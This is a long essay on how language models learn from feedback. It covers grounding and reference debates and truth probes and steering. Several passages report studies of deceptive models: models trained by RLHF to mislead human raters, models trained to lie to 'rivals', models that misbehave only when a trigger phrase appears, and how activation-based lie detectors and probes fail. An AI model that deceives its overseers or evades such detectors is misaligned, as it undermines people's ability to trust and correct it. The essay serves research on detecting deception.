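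Ma and colleagues measured each word's surprisal in real sentences, or how improbable it was under the student model, and counted the training steps until surprisal fell halfway to its lowest level. For common words in the BabyLM text, this took about 870 steps with next-token prediction alone. It took about 790 when only the student's own attempts were added, 400 with only the teacher's demonstrations, and 125 with both. The advantage of adding both was smaller under a range of mostly stricter thresholds, at about 890 steps compared with 1,500 for next-token prediction alone. When the student trained on books instead, adding only its own attempts slowed learning slightly.

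Practice was therefore most useful alongside an example of how to do better. This resembles how Goldstein and Schwade's babies learned from speech that came in response to their babbling. But the teacher model continued the shared opening the same way whatever the student wrote, so its demonstrations were not replies to the student's attempts. The student may have gained simply from seeing good and bad continuations scored side by side.

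In this experiment, "learning a word" also means learning to predict where it occurs in text. A model could learn "ball" in this sense without connecting the word to any actual ball.

### A model that has something to describe

Feedback could make any of these models less likely to say "he a lion", but there was no animal present for which "lion" could be the wrong word. Their results are evidence about the form of language and behaviour in conversation, but not about reference.

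Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2021), in *Modeling the Interaction Between Perception-Based and Production-Based Learning in Children's Early Acquisition*, trained a model to describe pictures, using 10,000 clip-art scenes of two children, Jenny and Mike, with various animals and objects. People had written six short descriptions of each scene. In the first stage, the model saw a scene and learned to predict the words of its descriptions. In the second, it described scenes itself and received a reward based on how closely its words and phrases matched the six descriptions.

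Each test item paired a picture with two sentences, and the model had to give the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers balanced the sentences so that a model using only the text would score 50 per cent. Feedback raised accuracy on verbs from 55 to 77 per cent, and on matching verbs with the right nouns from 55 to 72 per cent. But accuracy at telling Jenny from Mike fell from 87 to 79 per cent, because the model had come to describe Jenny more often and so received less feedback about the difference between them.

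Periodically returning to the human descriptions during the second stage prevented this drift. Accuracy on Jenny and Mike stayed at 87 per cent, and the average over all tests was 79 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the first stage alone. When the researchers alternated the two kinds of training from the beginning, the model did no better than guessing. Rewards could help only once the model's descriptions were partly sensible. The storytelling study found a similar threshold, as a student model that had seen only 20 million words did not really improve.

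In this case, feedback did improve results on a forced-choice test of meaning, probably because the reward contained far more information than a caregiver's "Hm?". Each score compared the model's sentence with six correct descriptions of the same scene. Nikolaus and Fourtassi acknowledge that this information is ideal and that real feedback is much noisier.

Still, the model had already learned from those same descriptions by imitation, so the second stage gave it no new facts about the pictures but made better use of facts that were already available. Next-word training may let a model guess many verbs from the surrounding words, whereas a reward for the whole description penalizes verbs that don't fit the picture. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

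An earlier study, *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* (Najnin and Banerjee, 2018), also connected words with things in view. Its artificial agent used reinforcement learning to link words in a caregiver's speech to objects around it. The rewards relied on a built-in assumption that new words go with new objects, so they too were a substitute for a caregiver's real reactions.

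Nikolaus and Fourtassi proposed studying real caregivers' feedback as the next step, and their later work did so, but only with text. A model that saw scenes and got rewards based on what caregivers said about them would be more like the toddlers who learned "meeping" over video chat.

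## Can feedback make a model's states refer to things in the world?

Most language models take in and produce only text, with no scene to describe. A model could therefore write flawless sentences about lions even if its internal states were only about the word "lion" and the words that tend to appear near it, and not about the animals.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem for older AI programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his example of a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. A program's symbols likewise seem to have meaning only for the people who read them. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols could have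 meaning without such a reader.

Harnad's own answer was to connect some of the symbols to what the system senses. A learner who could recognise what roughly a thousand words stand for could then learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a sensory image is just another representation, so connecting a word to an image doesn't explain how either comes to be about something in the world.

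Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but nothing connects its signals to coconuts. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at practical questions like how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose instead that the castaways never notice the switch. This improves the thought experiment because it separates whether the octopus's replies are sensible from whether they mean anything.

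A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols. But similarity only relates vectors to one another, so it doesn't explain how they could refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this version of Harnad's puzzle the vector grounding problem.

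### Information and selection

They think that feedback can solve it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning kept the state because it carried that information.
2. Text carries information about the world, so states that a model forms by training on text can carry it too.
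3. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy selects states according to how the world is.
4. Some states in fine-tuned models therefore refer to things in the world.

The first premise comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state means depends on what it is for. The standard example is a state in a frog's visual system that triggers a snap of the tongue when something small and dark flies past, which is usually a fly but could be a pellet. The information the state carries can't by itself explain why snapping at a pellet is a mistake, because the state carries information about small dark things of every kind. The state's history can explain it, because frogs with this state survived thanks to the fact that most of what they snapped at was flies. The state therefore has the function of detecting flies, and it fails at that function when a pellet triggers it.

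Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses a state in frogs to show how precisely history can fix a function. Flies fed frogs because they were nutritious, not because they were small and black, so the state's function is to detect flies, or food. But Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that a similar state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects. On that account, a toad that snaps at a pellet has made no error. Because Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of content as scientific explanations, they consider worries about such differences misguided. But the difference matters in practice when the feedback comes from human raters.

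The second premise is easier to accept. People write about things they have dealt with, and the text keeps some of the pattern. For instance, stories tend to put events in the order they happened. A model is connected to those events through the writers, much as most people are connected through others to enriched uranium, which they can think about without ever having been near it. Williams points out a difficulty with such indirect links. People constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is near the writer. Text is more reliable about general facts, such as where coconuts grow. In a blog post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on human intermediaries.

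A model's states can also carry information about several things at once. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which text-trained models had similar activations for the names of similar colours, a modest but statistically significant match. Those activations carry information about colours, but they also carry information about how people use colour words, which itself reflects how the colours look. The match with the colours could therefore be a by-product of the match with word use. The second premise does not settle whether the activations refer to colours or to word use, so the argument depends on what training selected the states for.

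Coelho Mollo and Millière support the third premise with a simplified case. Judges compare pairs of answers and rank them only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and direct preference optimisation then makes the better answers more likely. In this case, training strengthens a state because the information it carries helps the model answer accurately, and accuracy depends on the world. The model doesn't have to be right every time, since a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it. The conclusion applies only to subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy.

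In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model meaning it would otherwise lack, because models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate matters. Very simple animals can have states that are about things, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states. This seems right, and the small size of fine-tuning is not an objection by itself.

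It is less clear that fine-tuning selects the states it leaves in place. Evolution constantly removes animals whose hearts work badly, so pumping blood explains why hearts are still here. A network's weights stay as they are until something changes them. Suppose a base model answers every question about French cities correctly. Under GRPO, these questions would contribute nothing to the update, because every attempt would earn the same reward. The penalty for moving away from the starting model would preserve useless states as well as useful ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that training would have changed a state if it had led to wrong answers, and that may be enough to give the state a function. Their argument is stronger when a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, because the information in a state then affects what training strengthens.

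### Truth or approval?

The most serious objection to the third premise is that raters reward answers they believe or like, whether or not those answers are true. A state that training selected because it earned approval might therefore be about approval.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and most people go on writing "Warsaw". Williams uses the case to separate the true answer from the most likely text, but it applies equally well to raters. Suppose a model sometimes answers "Warsaw" and sometimes "Kraków", and raters who missed the news prefer "Warsaw". Training then strengthens whatever states led to "Warsaw". If those states had the function of tracking Poland's capital, training has rewarded a failure, but if their function was to track what raters believe, it has rewarded a success.

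Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, follows the signal from rater to model. The rater compares a text with her own beliefs, and the model receives a number. That number changes if her belief changes, even when the fact hasn't, but stays the same if only the fact changes. The frog is different because the fly itself feeds it, with nobody's opinion in between. A reward model adds a further step between the rater and the model.

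The best reply starts with the fact that the raters learned "Warsaw" from maps, schools and newspapers, which were correct because Warsaw was the capital. On this view, the fact affected training through the raters' approval, and a few mistaken ratings after the move no more change the state's function than a few pellets change the frog's. The reply also needs an explanation of why training would favour a state that tracks truth over one that tracks what the raters believe, and that depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

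Suppose raters judge 1,000 statements and get 50 wrong. A model state that tracks truth will match 950 of their verdicts. If the 50 errors are random, nothing about a statement predicts them, so no other state can be expected to match more. If the errors are misconceptions that all the raters share, a state that tracks what such people believe can match all 1,000 verdicts, and feedback on those 50 statements will push training towards that state.

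Even with random slips, truth and the majority's belief coincide on every statement, so we can't tell them apart from the ratings alone. The dispute about the toads raised the same problem. The best reason to choose truth is that it explains why raters who formed their opinions independently agree. That reason is good when raters know the subject or check the answer, but poor when they all picked up the same myth. The third premise is therefore true of only some states. A state that tracks which city is in which country may well be about cities and countries, but one that tracks how confident an answer sounds may be only about what raters like.

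Approval and correctness diverge in practice. In an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training directly on correctness made answers more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, since advice either helps someone or doesn't. But a rater usually judges the advice before anyone has followed it. Rewards based on outcomes, such as whether a robot completes its task, would avoid this particular problem.

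The same qualification applies to a claim about belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a base model may have representations but suggests that it might have no beliefs, because truth is not the standard of correctness for any of its states. Fine-tuning that selects states for their contribution to truthfulness could supply that standard. But if the raters share enough errors, fine-tuning would instead make agreement with the raters the standard.

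### Could prediction be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that a base model could have states that refer without any feedback from raters. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but in 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that it had developed internal states that encode the board position.

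Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in its activations that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the network was using these states, not just carrying information that a probe could extract.

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer an explanation based on efficiency. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network that tracks the situation can predict text with fewer resources than one that memorises descriptions. Training on prediction would then favour a state because it tracks the situation, which is what the first premise requires. They limit the claim to narrow domains such as games, which have fixed pieces and exact rules, unlike ordinary conversation. They also suggest that examples in a prompt can set up a temporary function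 of this kind, as when a prompt pairs several colour names with their numerical values and the model has to work out the values for "cyan".

Othello may be an even more special case than they allow. The moves and the rules together determine the whole position, so the board in this experiment is a fact about the transcript. Newspaper reports about Poland can be false in a way that a transcript can't be false about its own board. Next-token training doesn't penalise a false sentence if it is the sentence people usually write. In Williams's original version of the Warsaw case, a base model that keeps answering "Warsaw" after the move still succeeds at its task. Othello-GPT is good evidence that prediction can produce states that track a hidden structure, and that the network uses those states. It is much weaker evidence that prediction can make a state's correctness depend on anything outside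 the text, which is what feedback about accuracy is supposed to add.

The theory also has odd results for networks that process images. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, refers to anything, because it has no standard of success beyond the matching. The network that Vong and colleagues trained on a child's head-camera videos learned in much the same way. It could pick the picture of a ball out of four, yet on this account it is a worse candidate for reference than a chatbot that has never processed an image but was trained on ratings from people who checked its facts. This ranking is hard to believe, which is a reason to take seriously theories that don't require selection.

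### Inheriting reference from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a word can refer to something without being grounded in the individual who uses it. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, people can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy with no perceptual contact, because they belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. A model trained on what the community has written may inherit the reference in the same way. If so, "Andromeda" already refers to the galaxy in a base model's output, and preference training could change what the model says about Andromeda but could not be the source of the reference.

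This theory fits the way names work better than the selection theory does. A child who hears "Andromeda" for the first time can ask what it is, and the question is already about the galaxy, even though the child has no record of getting anything right about it. The claim that a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense still needs defending. A photocopier also produces words with a long history, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that its copies get their meaning from whoever wrote the original, whereas a model mostly writes new sentences. Both theories could be true, because this one is about words and the selection theory is about internal states. The word "Andromeda" in a model's output could refer to the galaxy even if nothing inside the model did.

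*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) proposes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language and falls short of human reference. It rejects the view that reference is a single fixed link between a word and an object.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a community's use of words is not enough to settle which meaning a speaker expresses. In one of their examples, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone listening assumes she means the sports kind, but most people would still judge what she said to be false. English allows both meanings, so Sita's intention must settle which one she expressed. If she were only repeating a remark she had overheard, the first speaker's intention would settle it.

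Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since someone has to intend to follow one set of conventions rather than another. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in British English but only footwear in Canadian English. They hold that language models have no such intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning, although readers can still learn true things from the outputs.

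The example is convincing about "bat", but settling which kind of bat is meant may not require a full intention. A model's vectors for a word depend on the surrounding text, so its states will differ between a sentence about a cave and one about a cricket match. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an output gets its meaning from the states that produced it. If those states are about anything, they could settle which kind of bat the sentence concerns, whether or not the model meant anyone to understand it. So the dispute again depends on whether the states have content. For someone who insists on intentions, feedback would matter only if it produced them, and learning from which of two answers a rater preferred doesn't obviously do that.

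### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill questioned in 2022 whether meaning requires reference. On their conceptual-role view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice or a prime number, and people learn what a quark is mainly by learning how it relates to other concepts in physics. Text is an excellent source of such relations, so a base model could acquire a lot of meaning from it.

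Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for words like "and", whose meaning consists entirely of the inferences they allow, but not for words like "Paris". Relations alone don't determine which things they relate. In an exaggerated example from Williams, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would still not be representing asteroids. Piantadosi and Hill can consistently reply that their theory is about meaning and that reference is a separate question, but this doesn't explain why a sentence about Paris can become false when the city changes.

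On the conceptual-role view, feedback can change meaning directly. Suppose a base model regularly infers "this remedy is safe" from "this remedy is natural", and raters give that inference low ratings until the model stops making it. The role of "natural" in the model has changed, so its meaning has changed slightly too. This change affects the model's behavior, so researchers might detect it by testing the model's inferences or comparing its activations.

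*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) defends a related but more radical view, that truth and reference are parts of the practice of using language. When a model outputs that a claim is true, the output expresses a commitment within the conversation, not a match between the claim and the world. The choice between truth and approval then matters much less. But this view makes it hard to explain what all the raters would have got wrong about Poland.

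### Contact with the world at second hand

Cojocariu rejects the selection argument, with an objection that would apply even if the raters were better. A frog whose internal state acquires a function goes hungry when that state fails. A language model also undergoes selection, but its connection to the world depends on the raters' contact with the world, and training selects it for producing text that satisfies them. For Cojocariu, grounding starts with an organism's own encounters with things that matter to it. A child meets cats before learning the word "cat", and then connects the word to that experience.

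To show what borrowing leaves out, Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model from Earth. Gravity there is 0.38 times as strong, "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum, and the settlers soon use words like "heavy" and "storm" differently. The model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself, and would begin to change only if a later training corpus included new text from the settlers.

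The case shows that the model is out of date, but something out of date can still be about the world. An old map can be wrong about a city's new streets only because it is a map of that city. Cojocariu also overlooks preference training. If the settlers rated the model's answers, they would mark down advice to step outside, and the model would change because of what the Martian atmosphere does to people, without reading any new text. Cojocariu would answer, correctly, that the settlers are the ones in contact with the atmosphere. But a person who learns from a doctor that a mushroom is poisonous also relies on someone else's contact with it, and her belief is still about the mushroom.

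Unlike a language model, which has never handled anything, she has handled other mushrooms. The disagreement is over whether some direct contact with things has to come before reference, and the studies of children do little to resolve it. The toddlers who learned "meeping" had already been watching and doing things for about two years, as Cojocariu's order of events requires. That shows how children come to refer to things, but it doesn't rule out something else doing so by another route.

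### Identical weights, different content

Coelho Mollo and Millière show how much history matters on the selection theory by imagining a network whose random starting weights happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. It would give the same answers, but its states would refer to nothing, because no training had given them a function. In a second case, a network trained only on next-token prediction ends up by luck with the weights of a model that also had preference training. Its states could have whatever content prediction can supply, but they would lack any content that the other model got from its raters.

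*Agentic Large Language Models* also summarises Ellie Pavlick's argument that researchers should settle questions about grounding by studying a model's representations, not by thought experiment alone. This approach is reasonable on the conceptual-role view but incomplete on the selection view, because probing and changing activations can show what information a state carries and whether the model uses it, but not why training kept the state.

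Researchers could test a probe on statements that raters get wrong, to see whether the state follows the facts or the raters. This would show what the state responds to now, but not its function, since the frog's state responds to pellets without having the function of detecting them. Evidence about function comes from the training history: what the raters had to judge, whether they checked, and which mistakes they shared. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model on questions about capitals. One company's raters look up every answer and the other's go by what most people think, but they give identical verdicts on these questions, and the two models end up with identical weights. A state that refers to Poland's capital in one model might refer to popular opinion about it in the other, and every probe would give the same reading on both.

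## How can one tell what a model represents as true?

To build a probe for truth, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used templates to produce thousands of statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and ran them through models from Meta's Llama 2 family. They recorded the activations at the end of each statement, partway through the network. They had already found, by copying activations between runs, that these activations affected whether the model called the statement true.

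The simplest probe uses a difference of means. Average the activations for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

The result, called a truth direction $\theta$, is an arrow from the typical false statement to the typical true one. A new statement with activations $x$ gets the score $\theta \cdot x$, computed by multiplying the matching numbers in $\theta$ and $x$ and adding the products. Statements further along the arrow score higher.

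Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model processes one true and one false statement about each of three cities.

| City | True statement | Score | False statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | (3, 2) | 11 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Ordinary | (5, 4) | 19 | (2, 3) | 9 |
| Famous | (7, 6) | 27 | (4, 5) | 17 |

The true statements average (5, 4) and the false ones (2, 3), so the truth direction is their difference, (3, 1). The score halfway between the two averages is 14, and a probe that labels everything above 14 true classifies four of the six statements correctly. It misclassifies the obscure city's true statement, which scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11, and the famous city's false one, because fame also raises the score.

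Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Here the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a probe that always ranked the false statement higher would score 0.

The direction (1, −1) works better. Fame raises both numbers equally, so it cancels out, and every true statement scores 1 while every false one scores −1. Methods that allow for variation within each group, such as logistic regression, find directions like this.

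### Steering

Steering tests whether the model uses the direction a probe has found. Researchers add that direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

In the example, adding (3, 1) to the false statement about the ordinary city gives (5, 4), the position of the true statement about that city. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (3, 2), the position of the true statement about the obscure city. So although (1, −1) makes the better probe, it is less precise for steering, because adding it changes fame as well as truth.

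Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking models to label statements about Spanish words as true or false. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. An effect of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction built from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85. Logistic regression on the same statements gave a direction with an effect of only 0.33, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the effect was 0.81 for difference-of-means and 0.61 for logistic regression.

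Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a stricter comparison in three newer models. Stronger steering disturbs everything a model does, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probes steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the difference of means.

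Steering can also work for the wrong reason. Marks and Tegmark built one direction from text that stated no facts and differed only in whether its last word was likely or unlikely. As a truth probe, this direction did worse than chance on some sets of statements, yet steering the smaller model with it had an effect of 0.70 on the false Spanish statements. Truth and likelihood are closely correlated in those statements, which may explain the effect. A convincing steering test would therefore need statements whose true version is less likely than the false one.

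### Decodable, used, believed

Even a probe with a good score may have learned something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on plain statements and got 83 per cent accuracy on scientific facts. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41 per cent. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53 per cent. A probe for truth should be as accurate on negated statements as on plain ones, so these probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in plain statements.

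Better data can fix some of this. Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their negations. Negations also help separate truth from likelihood, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

Separating truth from common belief is harder. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate the two with their data. A probe fitted on statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary could therefore give the same reading whether preference training taught a model to track truth or its raters' beliefs.

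Even if a probe tracks truth, the model may not use what the probe has found. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. Her forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what he says, but he doesn't believe her forecasts and invests according to his own.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in Google's Gemma 2 9B while it was instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features. Only about 12 per cent of the features that a truth probe weighted most heavily were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features reversed between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that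 mattered only to the probe reversed about 6 per cent, and removing random ones reversed about 1 per cent.

Removing the shared features made the model more inclined to answer "False" whether or not a statement was true, so it did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way.

A representation must do more than affect one word to count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate about things the model could have learned. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a statement leaves the verdict unchanged and negating the statement reverses it. The same method of reading the representation should work across subjects, from cities to numbers. The model should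 also use the representation as one would use a belief.

One of their examples shows how demanding this last condition is. Suppose researchers push a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then ask the model what to bring outside in the rain. If the state works like a belief, the model should stop recommending an umbrella. Most steering tests only check whether the model labels a statement true or false, and a state could control that label without affecting the model's advice. The right result also depends on the model's goal, since a model trying to deceive needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does.

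The evidence may never settle what some models believe. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that other researchers had trained to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. Such a model might be deceiving strategically or just carrying out a conditioned reflex. *Did You Lie?*, an evaluation of lie detectors, found that for most existing models trained to lie, there was no good evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. The written reasoning of its 13 new test models did provide such evidence. Every detector based on activations did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

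### When truth and the required answer coincide

A probe's score can collapse even though the truth can still be found in the model's activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B on a small deception game. The prompt stated a secret number, 0 or 1, and a user who claimed to be either an ally or a rival asked for it. The training rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In the test, the model answered falsely every time a rival asked. It had to answer in letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which letter the model would produce.

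A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. If the activations had lost all information about the number, the probe would have been guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The activations therefore still carried information about the number, and the low AUROC doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

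The labels caused this result. With an ally, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a "truth probe" and a "required-answer probe" fitted on those conversations are the same probe. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the required answer must add up to one, and an AUROC of 0.006 for truth means 0.994 for the required answer. The researcher could not have determined from the conversations with allies which of the two the probe would follow.

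Jayabahu then fitted a probe on both kinds of conversation, and it scored 1.000 on the same activations from the conversations with rivals. The activations must have contained something about the true number beyond the required answer and whether the user was a rival. If the probe had combined only those two, a required answer of 1 would have had to raise its output with an ally and lower it with a rival, and no fixed weight can do both.

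That does not show that the model believed the truth while lying, because the prompt had stated the number and the probe may simply have found a copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the number by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation again reached 1.000, but only in the deeper layers. When the number was stated, a probe could find it by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But that model was following an instruction to deceive, and none of the models tested on this version deceived reliably.

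The comparison between the two probes was also uneven, because the second had about twice as many examples. Jayabahu did not find that the reward-trained model used what the second probe detected. Steering with that probe's direction made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

Researchers comparing several models must also decide whether to fit a new probe for each. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen differently worded system prompts without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each prompt, again using only conversations with allies, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 when tested on conversations with rivals. A single probe, fitted under one other prompt and then frozen, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect with allies. If the fourteen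 prompts had been stages of training, the refitted probes would have made it look as though training repeatedly destroyed and restored the model's representation of truth.

A frozen probe can also mislead. A probe that Jayabahu fitted on the game with a stated number fell to 0.282 on the queue version, but a refitted probe reached 1.000, so the information was there in a different direction.

### How prompts and tasks move the direction

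The same statements can also produce different truth directions depending on what comes before them. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared statements presented alone with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles. Adding the question also made probes fitted without it much less accurate at some layers. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Comparing a base model given bare text with an Instruct model given a question in a chat format could therefore easily mislead, because the prompt alone could make their truth directions differ.

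A probe's results also depend on the layer it is fitted to. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but did well on them by the middle layers. Someone who looked only at an early layer would conclude that the model does not distinguish truth from the absence of "not".

Probes can detect less on harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues used statements about how many of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these statements, while one fitted on lists of five reached 0.82. For sums with three operations, even a probe fitted on such sums reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether they were correct. Poulis and colleagues did not check the models' own answers, so the models may not have worked out the sums. All four models were also small,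 with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Telling a model to lie changes its internal features more than asking it a neutral question does. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements with instructions to be honest, instructions to be dishonest, or no instruction about honesty. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal features were nearly the same with the honest and neutral prompts but shifted sharply with the dishonest one, most between about layers 10 and 16.

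Long and colleagues could still predict the instructed answer from the activations, and took this as a sign that the model kept the facts and changed only how it chose its answer. That may be right, but their probes have the same ambiguity as Jayabahu's. Under an instruction to lie, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could predict it by tracking either the instructed answer or the truth. Long and colleagues did not use steering to test what the model relied on.

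### What to hold fixed across training stages

A researcher who wants to know whether a stage of training changed how a model represents truth should keep the following the same before and after it:

- The statements and everything around them in the prompt, including any chat format, and the point in the text where the probe takes its activations.
- The layers compared, preferably all of them, because training might move the information to a different depth without removing it.
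- The labels, with enough statements whose truth differs from what is likely, what most people believe and what the task requires the model to answer.
- The fitting method and the number of examples. Results from one frozen probe should appear beside those from probes refitted at each stage.
- The side effect of steering on unrelated text, since the same push may disturb one version of the model more than another.

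## Does preference training change how truth is represented?

Language models have a truth direction for simple facts before any feedback, and later training hardly moves it. When a model changes an answer to agree with a user, the new answer fits that direction poorly even in base models, and worse in chat models. It is harder to establish how much of that difference comes from preference training rather than the supervised fine-tuning before it.

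### A truth direction from prediction alone

Next-token training rewards a model for predicting false sentences as well as true ones, so it isn't obvious why a base model would learn to distinguish them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that the distinction helps with prediction because falsehoods tend to appear together. For example, an article that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat.

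They trained small networks on sequences of four items: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. Once a network has memorised the facts, it can predict the second attribute better by keeping track of whether the first was correct. After a correct one it can be almost certain of the answer, and after a wrong one it should treat every attribute as equally likely. When there are many possible attributes, this lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

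$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

The saving is about 0.69 when half of the sequences are true, but only 0.056 when 99 per cent are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer network to learn to represent truth. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data. After about 7,500 batches, its activations began to separate true from false along a single direction, and at roughly the same time it became less confident after a false pair.

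The network does this by comparing the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. If they match, the two signals largely cancel and leave smaller activations. A standard step then rescales the activations to a fixed size, which turns this difference in size into a difference in direction.

Llama 3 8B, a real language model, fits the hypothesis in one respect. The correct ending to a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones, and adding the truth direction tended to make it more likely again. A base model may therefore go along with a user's mistake partly because one mistake makes another more likely.

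The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in 2,913 news articles, two events labelled as certainly false appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks events that did not happen, and an article can report those accurately, as in "the minister did not resign". The finding shows that reports of non-events cluster, but not that false statements do.

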